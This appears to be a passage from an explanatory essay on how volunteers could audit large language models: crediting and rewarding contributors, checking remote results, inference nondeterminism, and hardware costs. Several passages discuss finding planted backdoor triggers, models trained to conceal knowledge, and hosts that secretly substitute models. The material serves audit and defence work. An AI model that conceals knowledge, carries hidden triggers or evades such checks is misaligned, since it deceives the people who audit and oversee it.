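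The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) uses volunteers' computers to look for very large prime numbers of the form 2ᴾ − 1. GIMPS's *PrimeNet Activity Summary* (2026) listed 288,753 registered users on 3 January, of whom 1,213 (0.4%) had been active in the past 30 days. The total includes people who signed up decades ago, so the percentage exaggerates how quickly volunteers leave, but when outsiders hear that a community has thousands of members, the figure is usually this kind of total.

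In a search, only active searchers add to the chance that somebody succeeds, so a membership count can greatly overstate a project's chances. Suppose an audit community has 5,000 members and each active searcher has a 3% chance of finding a trigger. If all 5,000 search, success is practically certain. With only 0.4% active, 20 people are searching and the chance is about 46%.

Relying on a small core has some advantages. Sauermann and Franzoni found that the most active volunteers were somewhat faster than the rest and had become faster with practice. But a project can lose much of its capacity when a few people leave, and whoever has the most money may come to dominate it. Luke Durant, who found the record prime announced by GIMPS (2024), used thousands of rented data-centre processors in 17 countries. This cost about $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find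 new largest prime number*. For the previous 28 years, all of the project's discoveries had come from ordinary personal computers.

Occasional participants can still supply ideas that the core group lacks. In one of the later Polymath projects, people on the fringe of the discussion wrote a larger share of the innovative comments than of all comments.

### Who gets the credit

Foldit first credited its players as a group. Cooper, Khatib, Treuille and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, listed "Foldit players" as an author and thanked more than 57,000 players for the gameplay that generated their data. Journals later wanted a name and affiliation for every author, so Foldit staff asked players who wanted to belong to the group to send in their real names. The Drugit paper names individual players in its author list. This lets them put the paper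 on a CV, but excludes anyone who prefers to stay anonymous.

Some volunteers have received individual credit, such as Hanny van Arkel, who co-authored papers about Hanny's Voorwerp. The Polymath participants chose a collective pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath. Sandin and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, since projects often give volunteers no credit.

Sandin and colleagues also explain why authorship is awkward for a crowd. Under the widely used guidelines for medical journals, an author must make a substantial contribution, help draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Two thousand birdwatchers may make a substantial contribution together even if none does individually, and it is unclear how they could all be accountable for sightings that a few of them invented. They see no such difficulty for the handful of volunteers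 who do most of the work. Researchers should offer those volunteers the chance to meet the other three conditions.

GIMPS has the most detailed rules for sharing a prize. It pays $3,000 for each new prime of the kind it seeks with fewer than 100 million digits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offers $150,000 for the first prime with at least that many digits. GIMPS's *Terms and Conditions of Use* divide that $150,000 equally between the discoverer, a mathematics charity, and the project itself. If two people find the same prime at about the same time, the first to report it wins. Discoverers have to keep quiet for up to 90 days while GIMPS prepares an announcement. GIMPS also disclaims responsibility for "poaching", in which someone tests a number assigned to someone else and makes the discovery first.

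Almost everyone in GIMPS will only ever find numbers that are not prime, so the project also recognises that work. *GIMPS PrimeNet reports* describes rankings based on how much work each volunteer has done, with separate lists for different jobs, including repeat tests of numbers that someone else has tested. When GIMPS announced Durant's prime, it named the people who had confirmed it and thanked the thousands who had eliminated other candidates. The official credit went to "L. Durant, M. Preda, G. Woltman, A. Blosser, et al.", which covers the discoverer, two programmers, the server's administrator and everyone else.

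### What attracts volunteers and what puts them off

In a 2014 survey of Zooniverse volunteers, cited in *Time-lapse imagery and volunteer classifications from the Zooniverse Penguin Watch project*, 90.6% said they liked contributing to scientific progress and 84.7% said the projects fascinated them. Many also hoped to discover something new. In one Zooniverse project, volunteers did more when a message told them they were the first to see an image.

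The way a task is described to volunteers can change how they do it. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, invited 3,300 Zooniverse users to describe photographs of East African rangeland, and 197 took part. One version of the invitation added that the work would advance crowd science and machine learning, another that it would save the researchers time and the cost of hiring students, and a third added nothing. People who received the plain version classified more than twice as many images as those told about saving labour. However, they answered every question about an image correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the group told about advancing science and 45% for the group told about saving labour. Only the difference between 35% and 49% was statistically significant. After adjusting for accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found that the three groups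 had done about the same amount of useful work. Auditors who count only completed tests could therefore mistake careless volunteers for productive ones.

Less evidence exists on why people leave, partly because those who have left are harder to survey. Foldit's players complained of boredom when the puzzles became formulaic. Sauermann warned in an article from Georgia Tech that people asked to help with subjects that seem dull or unimportant "may just prefer to watch television". Sandin and colleagues think a lack of recognition may discourage some volunteers, but that many would be content with an acknowledgement instead of authorship.

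This is bad news for replication, which offers no chance of being first and may involve hours of rerunning someone else's prompts.

### A contest that paid for sharing

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, ran an open contest with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants received small neural networks with random parameters and had to use those parameters to predict each network's average outputs. The contest allowed too little computing for entrants to find the averages by running each network many times. ARC hopes such methods will eventually help predict what a deceptive model would do in untested situations.

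The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes. Some of the money was for the best scores, $10,000 was for contributions to the algorithms, and ARC could award some at its discretion for helping the community. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311 entrants, wrote a detailed account of what followed. One participant published two large sets of networks with known answers, which at least three entrants used. Twenty entrants published their findings, including many near the top. Some of the most useful results were negative, such as one team's finding that even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have come only about fifth, which meant others could stop refining them.

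Entrants also checked the contest itself. One found a bug that roughly doubled the available computing, used it, then reported it and declared their own top-ten score invalid. Other teams measured the noise in the scoring, checked how it counted computation, and estimated the highest accuracy an entry could reach. Their results suggested that the top scores could not be genuine, and the organisers eventually removed two entries. AI agents ran most of the experiments in the final reports under human direction, so a small group could do far more work than its size would normally allow.

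Many participants still did not publish their methods. One participant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that beat their own, almost none of them with a published method. A prize for the best score encourages this secrecy, because if the leader publishes a method, a rival can copy it, add one improvement and take the prize. The prize for contributions instead rewarded people for explaining their methods.

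Splitting a prize does not entirely solve this. In a contest to find backdoors planted in an image-recognition network, which ended in 2024, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $1,000 per backdoor, shared among everyone who identified it. It also offered them authorship of the final report. Entrants had to submit code that reproduced their method. They did not have to race to be first, but each extra winner reduced the others' share of the money, though authorship did not shrink in the same way. Entrants therefore still had a financial reason to keep a promising lead private until the deadline.

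### Paying for more than the find

Volunteers who find something get the rewards because a find is easy to recognise. It has a date and a discoverer, and others can check it. A replication adds credibility to a find but rarely makes the news. A report of finding nothing is only as informative as the search behind it, and someone could claim to have searched without doing so.

GIMPS can reward failed searches because each one settles a definite question. Its server assigns a number, the volunteer's computer tests it, and the project can cross that number off. An auditor who reports only that they looked for a backdoor and found none hasn't settled a question in this way. They could come closer by reporting the exact copy of the weights, the settings, every prompt they tried and every reply.

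A registry could collect such reports and hand out the next batch. Suppose 100 volunteers each test 10 of 1,000 possible triggers. They will cover the whole list if the registry gives each of them a different batch, but only about 63% of it if they choose at random, and less if everyone starts with the obvious triggers. The organisers can then repeat some batches to see how often volunteers miss something. For tests of dangerous capabilities, however, a public list of attempts could also help attackers, so the registry might have to keep some entries private for a fixed time, as GIMPS does with its discoveries.

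A replication bounty should pay for a properly documented rerun whatever the result, since paying only for confirmations would encourage people to confirm. It should also go to somebody other than the finder. Durant helped run the confirming tests on Durant's own prime. That matters little for a number that several others also checked, but it would matter more for a disputed claim about a model's behaviour. Authorship could go to people who built the registry or ran many of the failed searches, on terms announced before anyone finds anything.

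Assigning everybody a batch, though, can make volunteers more likely to miss things the project isn't looking for. In *The training–discovery paradox*, Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues (2026) examined 206 discoveries by volunteers. Of the discoveries by people trained with explicit rules, 87% were things the project was looking for, compared with 44% for people with no training. Most of the trained volunteers were on Zooniverse and most of the untrained ones on eBird or iNaturalist, a site for recording wildlife, so differences between the sites could explain the gap. But in a separate eye-tracking experiment, people trained with explicit rules looked 34% less often at features that the rules did not mention. An audit would do well to leave some of its volunteers without a list and to credit them for time spent exploring, even when they find nothing.

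## Checking results that come from strangers' computers

A project that pays volunteers for failed searches needs a way to check that the volunteers ran them. Honest volunteers can also send back wrong answers if their computers overheat or have faulty memory. Volunteer-computing projects, which send calculations to the public's computers, have dealt with both problems for more than twenty years, mostly by running the same calculation twice and comparing the answers. This is harder with language models, because two computers can run the same model on the same prompt and produce different text even when both volunteers are honest.

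### BOINC and the second copy

BOINC is free software from the University of California, Berkeley, best known for running SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices across some 30 projects. The projects had to treat every device as anonymous and untrusted.

A project's server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, the server sends out more copies, one at a time, until enough results match (a quorum) or the job reaches its limit on copies. This at least halves the useful work that the volunteers' machines can do. If 2% of results are faulty and faulty results never match each other, about 96% of pairs will agree and the average job will need roughly 2.04 copies. Almost all of the extra computing is spent checking machines that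 were working properly.

BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, which lets projects check reliable computers less often. The server counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed the comparison. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends out second copies only some of the time, and less often as the count grows. This brings the average close to one copy per job. The server keeps a separate count for each version of a program, since some computers are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics chip. According to Anderson, the error rate stays low even if some volunteers are malicious. A low average error rate is less reassuring in a model audit, though, because a trusted volunteer could do a thousand routine batches honestly and then lie about the one that contained the trigger.

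The server also has to decide what counts as agreement, because different processors round numbers differently. If the rounding differences stay small, the project can accept any two results within a set tolerance. In many physical simulations, the differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these simulations, BOINC groups computers that produce identical results, either by operating system and processor maker or by exact processor model. It then sends every copy of a job to the same group. Grouping needs no extra copies, but jobs may have to wait for a second machine of the right kind, and comparing results within a group cannot reveal an error that the whole group makes.

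Comparison also fails if nearly every job has the same answer. A cheat can return the usual answer without doing any work, and two cheats will agree with each other. Anderson recommends making the program also return some numbers from the middle of the calculation. Searches for a backdoor have this problem because the usual answer is "nothing found". This is another reason to ask volunteers for every reply.

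### From double checks to proofs

For almost 25 years, the prime search GIMPS tested every candidate number twice. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, the second test took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later. The server compared the last 64 bits of the two final values and, if they differed, assigned more tests until two matched. Each run also shifted its starting value by a random amount, so that a software bug would affect different data each time and be very unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. The result was wrong in about 1.5% of tests that reported no serious errors and in about half of those that did.

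In 2018 GIMPS adopted a different test with a built-in check that catches nearly all hardware errors. GIMPS still needed second runs to guard against software bugs and forged results. In 2020 it added a proof, based on work by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak, that made most second runs unnecessary.

The test starts with 3 and squares it P times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2ᴾ − 1. If 2ᴾ − 1 is prime, the final value is 9. For the record prime that Luke Durant found, this takes about 136 million squarings. To prove the result, the volunteer also supplies some values from along the way. Suppose the volunteer claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y, and that the halfway value is m. The checker now has two claims, that T/2 squarings turn x into m and that another T/2 turn m into y. A random number r combines them into one:

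T/2 squarings of xʳ·m should give mʳ·y.

If either original claim is false, the combined claim is very probably false too. This halves the checker's work, and the checker can repeat the step. After eight rounds, the checker has only 1/256 of the squarings left to do, about 0.4%.

GIMPS says that checking a proof takes less than 0.5% of the work of rerunning the test, and expected proofs to nearly double its throughput in the long run. The main burden on the volunteer is uploading several hundred megabytes per test. GIMPS says nobody can fake a proof. Cryptographers have warned, however, that the proofs used in prime searches catch accidental errors but may not stop a malicious volunteer from getting a real prime rejected.

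The old method left a long backlog. GIMPS took until September 2025 to finish double-checking every candidate below a prime it had discovered seven and a half years earlier.

Proofs like this work because the arithmetic is exact and consists of one simple step repeated many times. Cryptographers have built proofs for language models too, but they are far too slow. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that one system, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds to prove each token from a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to check it. A reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 19 to check.

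### Why honest runs of a language model disagree

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, a volunteer can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, not rounding.

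Computers keep a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of additions for every token. The differences are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

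Even the same server can add numbers in a different order from one request to the next. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

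Outputs differ much more often between different kinds of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models at temperature 0 on three kinds of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, at least two of the chips produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that splitting a model across four chips of one type instead of two also generally made its probabilities less stable.

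An audit's overall figures should vary less than individual replies, because different text often leads to the same answer, but the figures can still vary a lot. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, chip and temperature the same and changed only the program that ran the model. One small reasoning model's score on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 62% to 78%. This was the largest gap, and in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test the gap was below six points. Some of the variation came from default settings that a user could correct. The choice of program also changed how often prompts designed to defeat the same model's safety training succeeded, by up to 8.9 percentage points. Pape and colleagues looked through 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely say which program they used.

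An apparent hardware difference may have a more mundane cause. Llama 3.2's chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's prompt, includes the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone could make results diverge on up to 37.6% of the problems.

### When the host changes the model

Researchers who rent access to a model must also consider whether the host is running the right one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial resellers, which mostly offer cheap access to closed models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing replies to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 failed. Such tests are probabilistic and don't show that anyone meant to deceive, but a researcher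 could easily publish a finding about the wrong model.

Mainstream hosts of open-weight models are more reliable, but some do not run the weights as published. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classified 36 services offering one of two Qwen and Gemma models. Ten used 4-bit weights, added their own instructions to the prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Hosts often disclose such changes, but someone who misses the notice will audit an altered model.

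### Matching the file and the arithmetic

A checksum shows whether two people have the same weights. The usual kind, SHA-256, takes very little computation and reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. In practice, any change to the file changes the checksum. However, a checksum can't show which file a remote computer loaded.

Identical weights can behave differently on different hardware, as CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated, so having the right file doesn't settle how the model will behave. An audit must therefore record what hardware the model ran on, and ideally it should test the model on the kind of machine that will run it in use. BOINC's practice of sending every copy of a job to similar machines is best for checking whether a volunteer did the work, but a project also needs some runs on different kinds of machine to find behaviour that depends on the hardware.

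Deterministic software removes much of the disagreement between honest runs by fixing the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines used routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, or 42 after they were improved. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program, adopted the same approach. The approach guarantees identical text only if both people use the same software on the same kind of chip.

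Matching text across different chips takes more work. A method called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits, which makes rounding differences too small to change most tokens. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of problems that diverged to at most 0.51%. Their own method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of most additions. It eliminated divergence in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, while 0.08% of problems still diverged in the other, and it ran 1.2 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. These tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, each on a single NVIDIA chip, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a model the size of Kimi K3.

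### Testing a host from its text alone

If a host will not cooperate, an auditor can compare its replies statistically with those of a trusted copy of the model. Early tests of this kind were easy to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a host could escape detection by mixing a substitute model's replies with the real model's. When 20% of replies came from the substitute, the test did no better than chance. It could also mistake legitimate differences in software for cheating.

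Mei and colleagues' method, API-TAIL, handles both problems better. The auditor sends about 200 prompts to the host and uses a local copy of the model to measure how likely that copy would be to produce each reply. An honest host's settings tend to make all the replies somewhat more or less likely, so the auditor first adjusts the local copy's temperature to cancel any overall shift. Replies from a substitute model should still stand out. The auditor counts the replies that stand out and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

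Among 26 ordinary hosts, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one data-centre chip.

The method has two serious gaps. In long replies, it almost never detected a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. In short replies, it passed nearly every host that used 4-bit weights. A pass is therefore decent evidence that a host is running roughly the right model, but not that it is running the published weights at full precision. The auditor also needs enough hardware to run the model locally, which rules out many volunteers for the largest models.

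### Fingerprints and shared seeds

A cooperative host or volunteer can provide stronger evidence. With TOPLOC, the computer generating the text also records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. Rounding has little effect on large activations, so the comparison can work even when the two computers use different chips. Checking is fast because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

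Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with several models, two types of chip and altered prompts, and found no false positives or false negatives. Recording the fingerprint added about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers warn that TOPLOC may miss slight fine-tuning and has difficulty distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculation.

TOPLOC has already worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using it to check text that strangers' computers generated for training a model. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The project could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of batches, because contributors did not know which ones would be checked and lost rewards for bad ones.

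However, TOPLOC shows only that the right model processed a text, not that the model wrote it, which is a weakness in an audit. A volunteer could invent a shocking reply, run it through the genuine model and submit a valid fingerprint.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Most software samples by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the volunteer and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. When rounding makes their choices differ, the volunteer's token should be a close second in the checker's calculation. An invented reply would contain many tokens with totals far below the highest.

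In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a 4-bit copy from an honest one almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the standard version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one of the three models. The volunteer only has to use an agreed seed, and at temperature 0 even that is unnecessary.

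A project does not have to check everything. If a volunteer fakes 5% of their replies, checking 60 at random will catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. But if the volunteer fakes a single reply out of 10,000, checking 100 will catch it only 1% of the time. The sensible policy is to check every reply that someone reports as a discovery, and sample the rest to make sure volunteers are doing the work.

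### What a stranger needs to repeat the result

A stranger repeating an audit that found one particular reply should try to reproduce that text, with the same seed and deterministic software if possible. If the audit found a rate, the stranger should expect a similar rate from different text. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs. Chance alone could easily move the count in a second 100 runs by up to about 13 either way, so a count of 20 would not contradict the first result. A larger gap might come from the software or the chip, which the stranger can investigate only if the original auditor recorded both.

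Karvonen and colleagues include the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed in their specification of a run. Pape and colleagues want researchers to report the software, and Zhang and colleagues want them to disclose which service they used. Together with the other sources of disagreement above, this suggests the following minimum record:

- **Model:** the exact version, a checksum for every weight file, and any quantisation or LoRA add-on.
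- **Machine:** the type and number of chips, and how the model was divided among them.
- **Software:** the program that ran the model, its version and the driver version, with the numerical precision, batch size, caching and any deterministic mode.
- **Input:** the complete text that reached the model, including the chat template, hidden instructions and date.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, seed, length limit, any limits or penalties on token choice, and whether step-by-step reasoning was on.
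- **Output:** every reply from every run, including failures and uneventful replies, preferably as tokens.
- **Grading:** the instructions to human graders, or the exact version and prompt of the AI grader, with the verdict on each reply.
- **Host, if the auditor rented access:** the company, the service, the dates, and the result of any check that it was running the right model.

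## What an audit costs in hardware and where the limit falls

Repeating an audit requires a computer that can run the model, and for large models the main obstacle is memory. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast only when the model's weights fit in the memory attached to them. A good home card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), which would fill 65 such cards.

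### The memory rule

A simple rule gives the memory a model needs, in bytes:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory.

A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 14 GB for its weights. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 GB.

Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the tokens so far, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. For example, a small model with 32 layers might keep two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes a number. That comes to 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Twenty such conversations at once would need 26 GB, which is more than the weights take up.

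The rule slightly underestimates the size if the developer stores some parts of the model in more bits than others. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 should need 1,400 GB. The actual files are larger because, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot stores the experts in 4 bits and everything else in 16. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* lists 1.1 trillion parameters for Kimi K2.5, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* guide gives its size as 600 GB, which is about 4.4 bits per parameter.

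| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | 24 GB home card | Workstation with one 96 GB card | Rented server with eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | 14 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unnecessary |
| 35 billion parameters | 16 | 70 GB | Only at 4 bits (17.5 GB) | Yes | Yes, but unnecessary |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | No | No | Yes, with H200s (1,128 GB) |
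| Kimi K2.5, 1.1 trillion | about 4.4 | 600 GB | No | No | Yes, with H200s |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1,560 GB | No | No | Yes, with B300s (2,304 GB) |

The H200 and B300 are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with 141 GB and 288 GB of memory respectively. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian computing centre Discoverer, explains how to run Kimi K2.5 on a single H200 server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reports that K3 barely fits on one B300 server. K3 needs at least 16 GPUs of the previous generation, the B200.

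### Compressed copies and smaller relatives

Someone without a server can compress a model further and keep most of it in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. Unsloth, which publishes compressed copies of models, reduced the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to 245 GB. It says this version runs at around 5 tokens a second on a computer with one 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 100 seconds, which is fast enough to investigate one odd reply, but 30,000 such answers would take about five weeks.

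Compression also changes the model. Unsloth's smallest copy of K3 takes 594 GB, and its most likely next token matches the original's only 79% of the time. An 861 GB copy matches about 90% of the time. Size also doesn't reliably indicate quality. In Unsloth's tests, another group's 619 GB copy predicted text far worse than Unsloth's own smaller copy.

An auditor could still use a compressed copy for a first search and then test anything suspicious on the published weights. Finding nothing on the compressed copy is weaker evidence, since compression may have removed the behaviour.

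Studying a smaller model from the same family needs even less hardware, but a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) instructed models to hide what they knew about a subject, such as athletes or wars, and trained a classifier to recognise these models from short stories on unrelated themes. The classifier sometimes did better than chance on models of about 8 billion parameters, but not on models of 70 billion or more. When the researchers used training instead of instructions to make models hide knowledge, the classifier worked at every size they tried, up to 32 billion parameters. A volunteer group that has tested its method only on 8-billion-parameter models therefore can't assume it will work on K3.

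### Renting and buying

In early December 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed a 24 GB RTX 4090 at $0.89 an hour, a 96 GB workstation card at $2.69, an H200 at $5.29 and a B300 at $10.49. Eight H200s, enough for DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5, cost about $42 an hour, and eight B300s, enough for K3, about $84. These prices change quickly. Less than two weeks earlier, Runpod charged $8.99 an hour for a B300, or about $72 for eight.

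Prices also vary widely between companies. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found median prices in November of $0.48 for an RTX 4090, $4.61 for an H200 and $9.32 for a B300, but individual H200 listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78. Only 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090, though more may have been available because many companies don't publish their stock. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100, an older data-centre GPU, as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026. An auditor who has to respond to a new release within days may therefore be unable to find a server, even with enough money to rent one.

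An auditor can pay less by using older chips. Hyperstack, a hosting company, ran K3 on 32 of its own H100s in July 2026 at $64 an hour, although it had to connect four servers. An auditor can also save money by accepting interruptions. Sarı found that companies typically discounted recent GPUs by about 46% when they could reclaim them at any time. This suits an audit made up of many separate prompts, because an interruption loses only the answers in progress.

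Buying hardware makes sense only for someone who will use it constantly. One user on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 estimated that 16 small desktop machines with enough combined memory for the model would cost about $100,000, but had not yet run K3 on them. The same money would rent the B300 server for about 1,200 hours, or 50 continuous days.

Beginners also pay for the server time they spend getting everything to work. Even at 10 gigabits a second, downloading K3 takes 21 minutes, which costs $29 if the server is already running. Keeping the files on Runpod's network storage costs about $80 a month. The astrophysicist saladino93 entered a contest to find planted backdoors and spent a few hundred euros on rented hardware, mostly on the last day and mostly on "making things work" (*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*).

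### What each kind of test needs

Sampling, which means sending prompts and collecting answers, needs no special hardware if a company already hosts the model. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on release day, most of them at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. To match that output price, a server rented at $84 an hour would have to produce about 1,550 tokens a second, which it can do only by answering many prompts at once. For a single user, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on 16 GPUs, without a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. At Runpod's rate for a cluster of similar chips, that speed costs about $400 per million tokens. An auditor who only needs answers should use a host, provided it passes the checks for remote computation.

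Commercial hosts rarely return activations, so an auditor who wants to read them usually has to run the whole model. An auditor who only needs activations for a fixed set of prompts, and no generated text, can use a slower method in which a program loads one layer from disk, runs every prompt through it, saves the results and loads the next. K3 has 93 layers, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, so each averages 17 GB and would in principle just fit on a home graphics card. A drive that reads 5 GB a second would get through the whole model in a little over five minutes. The method is far too slow for generating long answers, because each new token requires another pass through all the layers.

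Fine-tuning normally takes far more memory than running a model. In a common set-up, each parameter being trained needs about 16 bytes to store its value, the direction to change it, and a record of earlier changes. Training all of a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB. LoRA keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on instead. An add-on with 40 million parameters needs only 0.64 GB, on top of 14 GB for the fixed weights and working memory that depends on the length of the examples. With LoRA, a 24 GB card can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 96 GB card can fine-tune one with 35 billion parameters if the examples are short.

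LoRA helps much less with K3, because the original 1.56 terabytes of weights must still be held in memory. The software is also harder to set up. In the same contest, zxsimon had to write custom code to spread a 671-billion-parameter model across several GPUs and calculate how changes to its input would affect its output (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*). Fine-tuning a model of that size needs similar code.

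Comparing weights needs the least hardware. A program can calculate the difference between two models' weights one tensor (a grid of numbers) at a time. One of the attention tensors in DeepSeek-V3 measures 1,536 by 7,168, or about 11 million numbers, and takes up 22 megabytes at 16 bits per number. A laptop can easily compare two of these. The auditor needs enough disk space to store the models, or can download and delete one file at a time. The comparison doesn't require running the model, and saladino93 used it on 671-billion-parameter models after deciding that running them would cost too much. Someone still has to run the model to confirm what a suspicious difference does.

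### Which jobs volunteers can share

Prompts are easy to divide among volunteers because no answer depends on another. A hundred volunteers can each send 300 prompts to a host, or run the same 7-billion-parameter model at home, and combine the results. They can also split a comparison of two models' weights by layer, or each fine-tune a small model on different examples.

A single large model is much harder to divide among computers in different homes. Within a server, GPUs often split every layer between them and combine their results. vLLM describes a basic arrangement in which they do this twice per layer, or 186 times per token for K3. If each exchange took 30 milliseconds over the internet, K3 would spend about 5.6 seconds per token on communication alone.

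Giving each volunteer whole layers reduces the number of exchanges. In Petals, a research system from 2022, each volunteer hosted a few layers of a model and passed the activations to the next computer. It ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on consumer cards at about one token a second. K3 would need a chain of at least 65 home cards. At 30 milliseconds per step, a token would take about two seconds and a 500-token answer 16 minutes. The chain could process several answers at once, so its total output could be higher, but every volunteer would have to stay connected or have a replacement ready.

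Later volunteer projects have avoided the delay by giving every contributor a complete copy of the model. INTELLECT-2, whose contributors generated text for training, did this with a model of 32 billion parameters. This approach limits a project to models that a single contributor's hardware can hold.

Shared research services are a better way to study large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation and led by researchers at Northeastern University, hosts open-weight models and lets researchers send it code that reads or changes their activations. An ordinary computer is enough to use it, but researchers can study only the models it hosts. Other public programmes give researchers time on hardware. Ashok and colleagues used a national programme of this kind to run their experiments on Jetstream2, a computing system at Indiana University. Independent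 researchers without a university affiliation may find it hard to get an allocation.

Pooling money is probably easier than pooling hardware. If 100 volunteers gave $10 each, they could rent the K3 server for almost 12 hours. They would have to prepare the experiments beforehand, perhaps on a small model, so that they didn't spend those hours fixing bugs.

### The price of seeing something rare

The formula for independent searchers, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n answers, if it appears in each with probability p. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

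n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

An auditor needs about 30,000 answers to be likely to see a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. If it appears in none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one in 10,000 for the kind of prompt tested. This result doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. For example, a model that inserts flaws into computer code may give 30,000 harmless answers to questions about cooking.

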